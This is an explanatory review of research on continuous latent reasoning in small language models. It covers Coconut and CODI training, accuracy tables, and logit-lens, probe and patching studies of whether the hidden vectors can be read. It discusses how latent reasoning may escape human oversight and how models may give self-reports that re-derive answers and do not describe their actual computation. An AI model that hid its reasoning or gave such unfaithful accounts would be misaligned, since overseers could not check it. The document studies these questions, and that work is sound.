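# Can language models put their own continuous latent thoughts into words?

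## How models reason in vectors, and three ways to turn the vectors into words

In continuous latent reasoning, a language model works through the intermediate steps of a problem as lists of numbers and writes only the answer as text. The usual alternative is written chain of thought, in which the model writes its steps as ordinary sentences or equations before giving the answer. Latent reasoning is faster because the model doesn't have to write out its steps a fragment at a time, but people can't read the numbers without tools, as they can read written steps. Whether the model itself could put the numbers into words afterwards depends a good deal on how training shaped them.

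A continuous thought is a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers) that a model feeds back to itself as its next input in place of a word. Papers also call it a latent thought, latent token or latent state. The latent phase is the series of steps in which the model produces these vectors and no text.

### How a language model turns text into numbers and back

A language model handles text as tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or single characters. For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a vector that represents that token. Nearly all the experiments on continuous thoughts use one of two models. GPT-2, an early, small model that OpenAI made public, has 124 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and embeddings with 768 entries. Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta model, has roughly a billion parameters and embeddings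 with 2,048 entries.

The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, twelve of them in GPT-2. Each layer recomputes the vector at every position and lets it draw on the vectors at earlier positions, a mechanism known as attention. The vectors inside the stack are hidden states. The one that matters most here comes out of the top layer at the latest position, and papers write it h_t. As Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language* explains, this last hidden state holds what the model needs to predict the next token. A final component, the output layer, makes the prediction. It multiplies h_t by a large matrix W, which yields one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

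P(next token) = softmax(W h_t)

The model picks a token, adds it to the text, looks up its embedding and runs the layers again. Picking a token discards information. Suppose h_t gives one candidate a probability of 0.5 and another 0.3, and the model picks the first. The next input is the first token's embedding, which doesn't record that the second was a candidate, though later layers can still attend to the hidden states at earlier positions.

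Written chain of thought repeats this cycle many times before the answer, and the repetition improves accuracy. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 on school arithmetic in two ways. The version that went straight to the answer got 16.5% of test problems right, while the one that wrote out its steps got 42.9%, using about 25 tokens per problem instead of two.

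### Two tasks: school arithmetic and invented categories

Researchers train and test continuous-thought models mostly on two datasets, which behave so differently that it helps to know them before the methods.

GSM8k is a collection of grade-school word problems. GSM8k-Aug expands its training set to about 385,000 problems generated by GPT-4 and reduces the solutions to equations. One problem describes a company of 600 employees in which 30% got a promotion and 10% a bonus, and asks how many got neither. The dataset gives four steps: 600 × 30/100 = 180, 600 × 10/100 = 60, 180 + 60 = 240, and 600 − 240 = 360. A reference list of correct steps like this is called a gold trace. The test set has 1,319 problems. In *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models*, Yerram, He and Choi (2026) found that over half of the training set reduces to only 100 distinct problem structures, so a model can do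 well partly by learning templates. When they withheld some four-step structures from training, a CODI model solved 13.8% of the problems with those structures.

ProsQA, which Hao and colleagues introduced, is a search task in nonsense words. Each problem gives a set of statements, such as "Every terpus is a brimpus" and "Tom is a terpus", then asks a question such as "Is Tom a lempus or a scrompus?" The statements form a network, on average 23 names with 36 links between them, and only one of the two options is reachable from Tom. The gold trace is the path to that option: Tom is a terpus, every terpus is a brimpus, every brimpus is a lempus. The shortest path averages 3.8 links. The dataset has only about 17,900 training problems and 500 test problems. Guessing is right half the time, and GPT-2 trained to answer without intermediate steps of any kind already reaches about 76%, which alone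 makes high accuracy on ProsQA weak evidence of reasoning.

### Coconut: replacing written steps one at a time

Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), a method from Hao and colleagues, makes a small change to the model. Normally, the model converts h_t to a token and the token to an embedding, which becomes the next input. Coconut skips both conversions and uses h_t itself as the next input. The layers accept h_t because it has the same dimension as an embedding, and a normalization step at the top of the stack keeps it from being too large.

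Two special markers enclose the latent phase. The question comes first, then the start marker. The model computes a hidden state at the start marker and uses that vector as the input at the next position. It repeats this at each position until the end marker, where it goes back to writing tokens. Hao and colleagues tried training a small classifier to decide when the phase should end, but a fixed number of vectors worked about as well, so they used that. The model doesn't use its output layer during the latent phase, but a researcher can still apply it to the vectors.

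A model does not learn this from questions and answers alone. When Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 on the fully latent format from the start, it scored 14.4% on arithmetic, no better than with no steps at all. They instead train the model in stages. At stage 0, it trains on ordinary written traces. At stage k, training replaces the first k written steps with k × c continuous thoughts, where c is a number the researchers choose. For ProsQA, c is 1. In Tom's problem, one vector replaces "Tom is a terpus" at stage 1, and the model must still write the other two steps and the answer. At stage 2, two vectors replace the first two steps, and one written step remains. From stage 3, the model writes only the answer. For arithmetic, c is 2, and after three such stages an extra stage keeps the six vectors and removes any remaining written steps. The employee problem needs that extra stage because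 it has four steps.

The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is the standard one for language models, and its coverage is the important part:

L_k = −Σ_j log P(w_j | Q, z_1, …, z_n, w_1, …, w_(j−1))

Here Q is the question, z_1 to z_n are the n = k × c continuous thoughts, and the w_j are the tokens of the remaining written steps and the answer. The sum runs over only the w_j, not the question or the continuous thoughts. Training still shapes the vectors, because they are ordinary numbers inside the computation and the error at a later word flows back through them. This training requires an additional pass through the model for each vector.

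So no term in the loss compares z_1 with "Tom is a terpus". Hao and colleagues say the objective trains a vector to help predict what comes afterwards, not to compress the step it replaced. For *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) retrained Coconut and saved the model after every epoch (a pass through the training data). They also explain that at each change of stage, the replaced step loses its text target, and the vector that takes its place learns only through later tokens. Any readability in a continuous thought is therefore a by-product of learning to predict those tokens.

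Later stages can also erase what earlier ones taught. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, gave a finished Coconut model fewer vectors than usual. After its curriculum, the model should have written out the missing steps, but it often jumped to the answer. Mixing examples from earlier stages into later ones restored the written steps and raised GPT-2's arithmetic accuracy from 34.1% to 41.1%. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, used a related recipe, drawing examples from other stages with probability 0.3, but saw accuracy fall from 35.7% to 30.8%. Coconut models evidently differ depending on the details of their training schedule.

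### CODI: one model, two modes

*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) drops Coconut's training stages and trains a single model in two modes at the same time. In the written mode, the model learns to produce the gold trace and the answer as text from the question. In the latent mode, it takes the same question, produces six continuous thoughts between a start and an end marker, and learns to produce the answer. The written mode acts as the teacher for the latent mode. Unlike Coconut, CODI also passes each hidden state through a small two-layer network before using it as the next input.

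The loss has three parts, each with a weight:

L = α L_written + β L_latent + γ L_align

L_written is the standard next-token loss over the written steps and the answer. L_latent is the same loss over the answer alone, given the question and the six vectors. L_align carries the reasoning from one mode to the other. Both modes lead up to the answer with the words "The answer is:", and CODI compares their hidden states at the colon, the last position before the answer begins:

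L_align = (1/M) Σ_l | h_written^l − h_latent^l |

The sum runs over the M layers, and the bars mean an L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between matching entries (the paper's sample code uses a smoothed variant). Training treats the written-mode vectors as fixed targets, so the latent mode moves towards the written mode. The colon is used because its hidden state in the written mode has already taken in the whole trace. The idea is that if the latent mode can reach nearly the same state with six vectors and no text, it has captured whatever the trace contributed.

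Shen and colleagues removed CODI's parts one at a time on GPT-2. Without the alignment loss, arithmetic accuracy dropped from 43.7% to 24.5%, not far above the 19.1% of a model with no reasoning steps. Without the small network it was 42.5%, so that part is nearly optional. The most informative test kept the last step of the trace, which CODI normally deletes before training, and accuracy fell to 31.7%. In the employee problem, that step ends in the answer, 360, which the colon's hidden state could simply copy. Deleting the last step causes problems on other data. Bashir, Shomali and colleagues (2026), in *Is Continuous CoT Better Suited for Multi-lingual Reasoning?*, trained CODI on a version of the arithmetic set with solutions in natural-language sentences. They noticed that 28.3% of the traces had only one sentence, so the deletion left CODI's teacher with no reasoning steps for those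 problems.

CODI's alignment acts on one position after the latent phase. It assigns no step to any particular vector, so the third continuous thought isn't required to hold the second sum, or any sum at all. The same is true of Coconut, but CODI also has a written mode, which matters for self-description, as explained below.

### How well the methods work

The original accuracy figures date from 2024 and 2025, and several groups have since retrained the models. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) is the broadest of these studies. Its test accuracies, in per cent, are below, with the originally published figures in brackets where they exist.

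| Method | Arithmetic, GPT-2 | Arithmetic, Llama-3.2-1B | ProsQA, GPT-2 | ProsQA, Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 16.8 (16.5) | 30.1 (30.9) | 76.0 (76.7) | 87.8 |
| Written chain of thought | 41.6 (42.9) | 59.4 (61.6) | 74.2 (77.5) | 95.2 |
| Coconut | 33.1 (34.1) | 35.7 (45.3) | 98.0 (97.0) | 97.6 |
| CODI | 42.2 (43.7) | 56.0 (55.6) | 81.6 | 99.0 |

Most of these results replicate well. The CODI figure for GPT-2 arithmetic comes from testing the model that Shen and colleagues released, but Aswal and colleagues trained their own and got 41.8%. On the ProsQA validation problems, *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) reports 99% for Coconut and 85.3% for written reasoning. The exception is Coconut on Llama-3.2-1B arithmetic. The CODI team reported 45.3%, which Yerram and colleagues repeat without rerunning the test, but Dilgren and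 Wiegreffe got 35.7% and Cui and colleagues got 37.0%. The lower figure is safer to rely on, and it is only about six points above answering with no steps.

Arithmetic with bare equations is also close to the best case for continuous thoughts. Yerram and colleagues trained CODI on MATH, a set of harder, competition-style problems, using traces of a few hundred tokens that the models themselves had written. Llama-3.2-1B solved 23.8% with written reasoning and at best 9.9% with continuous thoughts. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the figures were 52.8% and 14.5%. CODI did worse with twenty vectors than with ten. The gap is smaller on the school problems with sentence-style traces, at 46% against 55% in the English runs of Bashir and colleagues.

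There is little work on larger models. Hao and colleagues tried Coconut on Llama models with three and eight billion parameters and gained 5.7 and 1.4 points, respectively, over answering directly, much less than on GPT-2. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained Coconut and CODI versions of a four-billion-parameter Qwen model. Almost everything researchers know about the inside of continuous thoughts comes from models with about a billion parameters or fewer, on problems with a few steps.

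### Three instruments: the logit lens, probes and patching

The logit lens is the simplest way to look at a hidden state. A researcher passes the vector through the model's own output layer, as if the model were about to write a word there, and reads off the most probable tokens. Dilgren and Wiegreffe call this vocabulary projection and keep the top ten tokens. For Coconut, this is the softmax(W h_t) calculation that the method skips. For CODI, the lens reads the hidden state before the two-layer network transforms it into the vector that the model receives as input. Both give a ranked list of single tokens, such as a few numbers and a punctuation mark, which someone still has to interpret. A list with "180" at the top suggests the first step of the employee problem, but it doesn't show whether 180 stands for promoted employees or for anything at all.

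A probe tests whether vectors contain one particular kind of fact, such as the value of the first sum. The researcher collects many vectors, labels each with that value, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the vector. If the classifier succeeds on new vectors, they contain the information in some form. Probes can find facts that the output layer would never rank highly, but the researcher has to think of the fact in advance, and a sufficiently powerful classifier may compute the fact itself. For example, given a vector that contains 4 and 24, it could learn to add them and report a 28 that the model never computed. For this reason, Aswal and colleagues also ran their readouts on a plain GPT-2 with no reasoning training, to see how much of a pattern comes from the readouts themselves.

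Patching tests whether a vector matters by replacing it with another and watching the output, but it doesn't turn the vector into words. Jin and colleagues replace all the continuous thoughts in a run with zeros, the average vector for that position, random noise of the same size, or the vectors from another question, then count how often the answer changes. The result can depend heavily on the replacement. With a CODI model built on Llama-3.2-1B and trained on ProsQA, zeros changed 36.9% of answers while average vectors changed 0.4%. A block of zeros is unlike anything the model saw in training, so disruption may account for some of the changed answers.

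Aswal and colleagues patch in the other direction, to restore an answer instead of breaking it. They run the model on question A and save its internal vectors, then run it on question B, which has a different answer. In a third run, again on question B, they insert the saved vector from A at one place and measure how far the output moves back towards A's. Their score is

IE = 1 − KL_patched / KL_corrupted

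where KL measures how far a run's output probabilities are from those of the original run on A. A score of 1 means that the one inserted vector brought back A's output completely, and 0 means that it did nothing.

A vector can pass the first two tests and fail the third. The output layer may rank "180" first at some position, and a probe may decode the same number, while the model gets its answer directly from the question and would give the same answer without the vector. Aswal and colleagues mainly argue that the readable patterns earlier papers took as signs of reasoning also appear in control models without the supposed mechanism, so a readout needs support from matched controls and an intervention.

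### Outside readout, trained decoder, self-report

People mean quite different things when they say that a model's continuous thoughts "can be verbalized." In an outside readout, researchers apply the logit lens or a probe to a vector and describe what it seems to hold. The model only supplies the vector. Shen and colleagues rely on this kind of evidence when they describe CODI as interpretable. They project its hidden states onto the vocabulary and often find intermediate results there.

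A trained decoder is a separate module that takes a continuous thought as input and generates text. SIM-CoT, a 2025 extension of Coconut and CODI, uses one. As Yerram and colleagues explain it, a second language model learns to write out the k-th reasoning step from the k-th continuous thought alone, and the error in its text counts towards the main model's loss. This supplies the text target that Coconut and CODI leave out. The decoder must see only the vector, because if it could also see the question, it might solve the problem itself and write a correct step even when the vector is noise.

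A self-report is text the model generates when asked what its continuous thoughts held. It is the only one of the three methods that fits the everyday sense of explaining one's reasoning. It is also the hardest to trust, because the question is still in the model's input, so the model can solve the problem again in words and present the result as a description of its earlier reasoning, which is called re-derivation. Neither CODI's loss nor Coconut's rewards an accurate self-report. Half of CODI's training consists of writing out correct steps from the question with no latent phase, which equips the model to produce a plausible trace when asked what it was thinking, whatever its six vectors contained. Coconut's curriculum, by contrast, teaches the model to continue from the vectors to the next step, never to state the steps the vectors replaced, and by the last stage the model writes only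 the answer.

Success or failure with one of these methods therefore does not imply the same result with another. Suppose the logit lens recovers 180 from a vector every time. It applies the output layer directly to the vector, but when the model later writes a report, it reaches the vector only through attention, from another position, and it has not been trained to retrieve the number from there and state it. The model could fail to report a number that any researcher can read, or report it flawlessly when the vectors contain nothing to read, by working it out again. A decoder can succeed where the logit lens fails, since it can learn a code that the output layer turns into noise, but the model may be no better at describing itself than before. When the logit lens finds nothing, the vector may still contain information in a form that the output layer does not pick out.

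A claim that a model can verbalize its latent reasoning means little unless we know who or what produced the words, and whether that person or system could see the question at the time. Putting a vector into words is harder when it holds several candidate steps at once, as Hao and colleagues believe Coconut's vectors do, because even a correct description of one candidate leaves out the others.

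## Reading intermediate steps out of continuous thoughts

A team has 3 members and recruits 5 more. Then each member recruits 2 more people. Finding the team's final size takes three steps: 3 + 5 = 8 members, 8 × 2 = 16 new recruits, and 8 + 16 = 24 people. Each step depends on the one before it, and there is essentially only one path to the answer, so it is clear which intermediate results an outside readout should recover. If a model goes through these steps in its continuous thoughts, the logit lens should show an 8 and then a 16.

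### Finding the 8 and the 16

In December 2025, a group of interpretability researchers looked for these numbers in a CODI model they had trained from Llama-3.2-1B. They wrote 20 word-problem templates like the one about the team, filled them with numbers from 1 to 10, and ran the model on about a thousand of the resulting problems. The model produces seven vectors per problem, one at the start marker and six in the latent steps that follow. On the team problem, the logit lens gave a high probability to 8 at the third vector and to 16 at the fifth. The other positions mostly yielded low-probability tokens with no obvious meaning.

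The same two positions held the two intermediate values in all the problems, including those the model got wrong, so reading out 8 and 16 doesn't guarantee an answer of 24. The 24 did not appear in the vectors, which is expected given that the model's training traces leave out the last step.

To find out whether the model uses the 8 and the 16, the researchers replaced one vector at a time with an average from other problems. At the third and fifth positions, an average from problems with the same intermediate value left accuracy unchanged, while an average from problems with different values lowered it noticeably. For the third vector in the team problem, the same-value average comes from problems whose first step also gives 8, whatever the story is about. An 8 from one story can therefore replace an 8 in another without lowering accuracy. At the remaining positions neither replacement had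 any effect, and even random vectors did no harm in the last two.

The researchers also tried to steer the answer. Suppose they replace the fifth vector in the team problem with the average for 20 instead of 16. If the model adds the value stored there to the 8, it should answer 28. The model gave the answer implied by the inserted value far more often than it did after a random vector was inserted, which suggests that the swap did more than disrupt the calculation, but it still didn't do so very often. The question still contained the 3, the 5 and the 2, and the researchers had found that the model could do part of the calculation from the question alone.

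So the researchers removed the numbers from the question. For each template, they made 50 versions with different numbers and averaged the model's internal vectors for the question text across all 50, which preserved the problem's structure but blurred its numbers. With this blurred question, the model almost never answered correctly. Restoring the continuous thoughts from the original run raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% on the untouched problems. Vectors averaged over other problems with the same intermediate values worked just as well, while vectors with different values didn't help. This suggests that the intermediate values are nearly all that these vectors contribute. But 20% is still far below 55%. In the team problem, the last step needs only the 8 and the 16. If the model relied on its vectors for both, blurring the question should hardly lower its accuracy once those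 vectors are restored.

### What the other vectors do

If only the third and fifth vectors matter, it is unclear what the others do. *Scratchpad Thinking*, a 2025 case study of CODI by Goyal, Peters and colleagues, proposes that the model stores numbers on even-numbered steps and calculates with them on odd-numbered steps. Interfering with the internal features that represent numbers did the most damage at the storage steps. When the researchers forced the model to answer early, accuracy jumped after the calculation steps.

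*neverix's shortform* on LessWrong reports a similar alternating pattern in CODI on GPT-2, found by averaging the model's attention over all its layers. Odd-numbered vectors showed an intermediate result under the logit lens and attended mostly to the numbers needed for the calculation. In the team problem, for example, a vector that reads as 8 would attend to the 3 and the 5. Even-numbered vectors read as random characters and attended mostly to the vector just before them. Later calculations then attended to these unreadable vectors rather than to the readable ones where the results first appeared. On this account, the model copies each result into a form that the output layer doesn't decode.

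These findings don't fully fit together. If the even-numbered vectors stored results, overwriting them with vectors from problems with other values should have lowered the Llama model's accuracy, but it didn't. Numbering may explain some of the mismatch. Dilgren and Wiegreffe count from zero, so the third and fifth vectors are their steps 2 and 4, which would make the readable vectors the ones that store results. A position whose vector has been overwritten may also recover the number by attending to the position before it.

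The alternation does not appear in every model, either. Dilgren and Wiegreffe saw it in CODI on GPT-2, but not in Coconut and not clearly in CODI on Llama-3.2-1B. Aswal and colleagues found a similar alternation in Coconut and in a GPT-2 trained only to write out its steps, so it is hard to attribute to CODI's training in particular. In every model they tested, the match between each vector and the written step in the same position fell sharply at later steps.

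### Searching for a known solution

The templates made the search easy because the researchers knew how many intermediate values there were and soon learned where to find them. Ordinary school problems vary in length and wording, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe wrote two search procedures for them and ran both on Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. They tested only arithmetic problems, because on the logic problems the models gave almost the same answers with no latent vectors.

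The first procedure, backtracking, checks whether a known correct solution is present. It takes the ten most probable tokens at each position and works backwards from the answer. For the team problem, 24 must be among the top ten where the model writes its answer, which is trivially true if the model got it right. The last step, 8 + 16 = 24, requires an 8 and a 16 at earlier positions. The 16 requires an 8 and a 2 before it, and the 8 requires a 3 and a 5. If every number appears in a workable order, the search counts the trace as found, without checking for the plus and times signs.

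How often this succeeds depends on what counts as a solution and where the numbers may come from. These are the results for problems that the models answered correctly:

| What the search accepts | Coconut on GPT-2 | The other three models |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset's own gold trace, with every number in the vectors | 54% | |
| Any of several valid traces, with every number in the vectors | 65% | 8% to 17% |
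| Any valid trace, with starting numbers allowed from the question | 93% | 65% to 71% |

The jump in the last row reflects a real difference between the models. With Coconut on GPT-2, the vectors often contain the starting numbers as well as the results. In one problem, Carmen does 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each, and the model has to find her total time. The 3 and the 10 are near the top of the list at the first vector, and 30 is at the top of the next. The 5 and the 8 appear further on, followed by 40 and finally 70. The other models' vectors usually contain only the results. On the team problem, a reader would get the 8 and the 16 from those vectors but would have to find the 3, the 5 and the 2 in the question.

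With ten tokens listed at every position, a trace could match by coincidence. To check this, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched the lists for five traces of the same length from unrelated problems. Even with numbers from the question allowed, the best of the five turned up only 2% to 8% of the time, so the lists don't fit just any trace. A harder control would use wrong solutions made from the question's own numbers, such as 3 × 5 = 15 and 15 + 2 = 17 for the team problem, since those numbers are the most likely to appear by accident.

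When a model answered wrongly, the search found a correct trace in 24% to 36% of cases. It could have done so in at most 46.5% to 56.0% of them, because a correct trace requires the correct answer to be among the top ten tokens at the answer position. One such problem asks how much money Bailey started with if she gets $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100. Coconut on GPT-2 correctly had 40 at the top of one list, but then added it instead of subtracting it and answered 140. The right answer, 60, ranked sixth. Both the correct and the incorrect path were readable, and the incorrect one was stronger. So finding a correct trace among the top ten tokens doesn't show that the model followed it.

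The search also misses some solutions that are probably in the vectors. In one problem, the gold trace adds 36 and 40 to get 76, then adds 46. Coconut's vectors showed no 76, probably because the model added all three numbers at once, a route missing from the list of valid traces. In another, the trace writes 30% as 30/100, but the vectors showed only a 30. In a third, the expected 21 was missing, but 210 and 2100 appeared where it might have been. Dilgren and Wiegreffe conclude that their figures are a lower bound on how readable the models are. That seems fair for correct answers, but the Bailey case shows that the search can also overestimate readability.

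### Proposing steps and testing them

Backtracking requires already knowing the solution. The second procedure, forward chaining, builds a solution from the vectors. It relies on the pattern in the team experiment that a given vector computes the same step across problems with the same structure.

At each position, forward chaining treats the highest-ranked whole number as the result of a step. It then tries every way of computing that number from two or three operands with the four arithmetic operators. The operands can come from the question, from earlier results, or from the list of likely numbers at an earlier position. For an 8 in the team problem, the obvious candidate is 3 + 5.

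To test a candidate, the procedure changes one of the numbers in the candidate, reruns the model, and checks whether the vector changes as predicted. If the third vector holds 3 + 5, changing the 3 to a 4 should change the 8 to a 9. Each candidate gets three such tests.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe work through a problem in which Ali has 22 medals, Izzy has 5 fewer, and together they have a tenth of all the medals given out. In CODI on Llama-3.2-1B, the third vector's top number is 17, which matches both 22 − 5 and 5 + 22 − 10. Changing the 22 to 23 doesn't separate the two formulas, because both then give 18, which is also the vector's new top number. Changing the 5 to 6 does separate them. The subtraction then gives 16 and the longer formula gives 18, and the vector's top number is 16. The subtraction passes all three such tests, while the longer formula passes one. The fifth vector's top number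 is 39, which matches 22 + 17, and this formula also passes all three tests. The last step, 39 × 10 = 390, passes two.

The score depends on how many of the three tests each step must pass. On 460 problems with distinct, single-token numbers, forward chaining found a complete verified trace for 93% of the correct answers from Coconut on GPT-2 when each step had to pass at least one test, 84% when it had to pass at least two, and 67% when it had to pass all three. Requiring only one pass is lenient, since the spurious formula for Ali's medals would also qualify. Requiring all three may be too strict, because the model may get the arithmetic wrong on the altered question, and then a correct reading of the original vector fails the test.

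Even three passes aren't enough to determine which formula the model used. In the team problem, 8 + 3 + 5 also makes 16, and because the 8 is itself 3 + 5, this formula still equals 8 × 2 when the 3 and the 5 change. Only changing the 2 would distinguish the two formulas, but the procedure changes only numbers in the candidate formula, so it leaves the 2 alone when testing 8 + 3 + 5. It favours steps with fewer operands, though, so it would normally reach 8 × 2 first.

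Verified traces were much rarer for wrong answers than for correct ones, by as much as 62 percentage points for Coconut on GPT-2. Failing to find a verified trace is therefore a warning that the answer may be wrong, which could make the procedure useful even to someone who doesn't care about the steps. Moving from GPT-2 to the larger Llama model changed the success rate by at most eight points for CODI but lowered it by up to 49 points for Coconut. Coconut on Llama barely outperforms answering directly, so its vectors may contain less reasoning to find.

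The forward chaining tests show that a readable number changes when the question does. They don't show that the answer depends on that number, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't claim that it does. The patching in the team experiment bears on that dependence, but only for templates with two intermediate values.

### What does not come out

In all these experiments, the readout is mostly a list of numbers. It rarely includes operators, so forward chaining has to try all four. A trace in plain words, such as "each of the 8 members recruits 2 people", is therefore partly the reader's interpretation.

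For CODI on Llama-3.2-1B, it also takes about 5,000 tokens to cover 90% of the total probability at a position, whereas the ten most probable tokens usually cover at least that much for the other three models. A top-ten list for this model therefore leaves out whatever the thousands of other tokens contribute.

The logit lens yields only single tokens, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe had to treat the first nonzero part of a number as the whole number, counting a 5 as 0.5, and they excluded multi-token numbers from forward chaining. The test also can't check a step based entirely on general knowledge, such as the number of days in a week, because the question contains nothing to change.

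Richer tools have had mixed results. In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, whose experiments include models of up to eight billion parameters, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a linear map from continuous thoughts to the model's hidden states at the end of each written step. They averaged small groups of neighbouring vectors to stand for one step. The map raised the vectors' cosine similarity to the written-step vectors by 0.61 (1 means the same direction). The researchers conclude that the vectors faithfully encode the reasoning steps. That conclusion may be too strong, because steps in school arithmetic resemble one another and a map can score well by learning what a typical step looks like. In their more direct test, the logit lens picked the right token 38% of the time.

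Another option is a tuned lens, which adds a small learned correction at each layer before applying the output layer. One researcher trained several tuned lenses for the Llama model from the team experiment, using 500 arithmetic problems. On the team problem, the plain logit lens showed the 8 and the 16, while a tuned lens trained on ordinary text also showed a 10, which the researcher took to be the model's final answer. The correct answer is 24. The 10 may reflect a mistake by the model, since 3, 5 and 2 add up to 10, or the lens may just be biased towards common numbers. One example is not enough to determine which. Lenses trained on the continuous thoughts did worse and mostly reproduced the output of the top layer, a sign of overfitting. One of the few readable words was "Therefore", which became more common from the middle of the latent phase onwards.

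### Longer chains

The team problem has two intermediate values. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied what happens with more. They trained CODI on a tiny model with three layers, using a task in which every step depends on the previous one. The model receives a list of numbers x_1, x_2, x_3 and so on. It starts with the first, then repeatedly multiplies by the next number, adds 1, and keeps the remainder after division by 50:

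s_1 = x_1, and s_t = s_(t−1) × x_t + 1 (mod 50)

With the list 6, 9, 4, the intermediate value is 6 × 9 + 1 = 55, which reduces to 5, and the answer is 5 × 4 + 1 = 21. The logit lens found this intermediate value throughout the latent phase, and a probe decoded it almost perfectly. The last number in the list did not appear in the vectors at all, and the model read it directly from the question when answering. The answer still depended on the vectors, since accuracy fell to 3.8% when Liang and Pan blocked the answer position from attending to them and the markers around them.

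With three steps, both intermediate values were readable. With four or more, only the last one or two were, even at 31 steps. Giving the model as many as 20 vectors didn't make the earlier values readable.

Liang and Pan attribute this to how much the answer depends on earlier steps. Multiplication modulo 50 often destroys information. If the multiplier is 10, previous values of 3 and 8 both lead to 30, because 80 leaves a remainder of 30, and later steps cannot recover which one it was. Multiplying by x merges d different values into one, where d is the greatest common divisor of x and 50. Only 20 of the 49 possible multipliers have d = 1 and merge nothing. In a long list, the final run of such multipliers averages 20/29 of a step. A model can therefore do well with a rough summary of the early steps and an accurate account of the last few.

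When the modulus is a prime number such as 41, no multiplier merges any values, so the answer depends on the entire list. Accuracy then dropped sharply, and even the last intermediate value disappeared from the readout. The same difference appeared when Liang and Pan replaced the arithmetic with arbitrary lookup tables, some of which merged values and some of which did not.

A model this small may not be a good guide to larger ones, but results on school arithmetic point the same way. For Coconut on GPT-2, Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a valid trace in 99% of correct two-step answers but only 38% of correct five-step ones. For CODI on GPT-2, the figure fell from 85% to 20%. They attribute the drop to the models' limited capacity for long traces. Longer traces also contain more numbers, and the search fails if it misses any of them. But the modular task suggests another possibility, that the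 model gets the right answer without ever having all the steps. In that case, a readout that reports only the last two steps would be accurate, and a better tool would not find the others.

### Is one vector easier to read than a page of text?

Most researchers expect continuous thoughts to be harder to oversee than written reasoning, but there is an argument that they are easier. Written reasoning may not stay readable, because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the final output, so training that changes the output can also change how the model writes its reasoning. Most of the computation also happens between the layers and is never written out. A continuous thought, on this view, packs a whole step into one vector, which should be easier to study than many tokens that depend on one another. Continuous thoughts are also less like ordinary output text, so training pressure on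 the output may affect them less.

Even one proponent of this argument thought its main claim was around 80% likely to be false, and said its weakest point was that a single vector may hold several ideas at once. The experiments above raise a more basic problem, because CODI's vectors don't seem to hold one thought each. Some show a result and others show nothing readable, and neverix's attention patterns suggest that the unreadable ones make sense only together with their neighbours. Critics add that writing a step down forces the model to pass through a state that people can understand, and that otherwise the computation between steps can become as tangled as training allows.

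The strongest reply is that Coconut and CODI both train on written steps, which could teach the model to go through the same numbers a person would write. Liang and Pan have some direct evidence of this. When they removed CODI's alignment loss, the last intermediate values remained readable, but when they also removed the written-mode training, those values disappeared. In their small model, at least, readability came mainly from learning to write the steps.

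Future models may learn latent reasoning through trial and error, with rewards for correct answers and no written examples. Nothing in that training would particularly favor putting an 8 in the third vector. Dilgren and Wiegreffe make a similar point about models that pick up latent reasoning during pretraining, the initial phase of learning from large amounts of text, and suggest testing whether their methods still work on such models. The tests would need some changes, since forward chaining looks for numbers in the form the output layer would produce, and a model trained without written examples might store them in another form.

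## Whether the continuous thoughts produce the answer

To explain an answer correctly, a description of a model's continuous thoughts has to say how they affected the answer, and sometimes they had no effect. Suppose a model answers 24 and its vectors are described as encoding 8 and 16. That description can be correct, but it doesn't explain the answer if the model would have answered 24 without the vectors. Researchers have tested whether the vectors affect answers by removing them, overwriting them, changing the questions and retraining the models. The results depend mostly on the task, and to some extent on the model and its training.

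### Ending the latent phase early

Coconut and CODI normally produce six continuous thoughts before they answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe inserted the end marker early, after zero to five thoughts, and recorded how many thoughts a model needed before its answer settled on the one it gives after all six.

On ProsQA, the task about Tom and the invented categories, the answer settled after an average of 4.0% of the latent phase for CODI on GPT-2 and less than 1% for the other three models. A GPT-2 trained to write out its steps needed 98% of them. PrOntoQA, a similar logic task with fewer distracting paths, gave the same result for the continuous thoughts. On arithmetic, the answer settled after 69% of the latent phase for Coconut on GPT-2 and 54% for CODI on GPT-2. On Llama-3.2-1B, the figures were 23% for Coconut and 38% for CODI. The models that write out their steps needed over 90% of them.

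The final answer can stay the same while its probability changes, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also tracked that probability. On the logic tasks, it stayed close to 1 however many vectors the model had. They then replaced each vector with the average vector for its position, which removes anything specific to the problem. Accuracy on the logic tasks changed by at most 0.2 points. On arithmetic, accuracy fell by 31.5 points for CODI and 26.0 for Coconut on GPT-2, and by 25.0 for CODI and 5.8 for Coconut on Llama.

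On Llama, the losses almost exactly cancel the advantage that continuous thoughts gave. CODI falls 25.0 points, from 56.0% to 31.0%, and Coconut falls 5.8 points, from 35.7% to 29.9%. Llama trained to answer directly scores 30.1%. On GPT-2, both models fall well below direct answering, to about 11% and 7% against 16.8%, so part of the loss there probably comes from disrupting a process the model had no substitute for.

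### One model that answers in three ways

On ProsQA, a Coconut GPT-2 beats one trained to answer directly by 22 points, which is odd if the vectors do nothing there. But differences in training might explain the gap. Coconut makes twice as many passes through the data, and its early stages include the gold traces, which the direct-answer model is never trained on.

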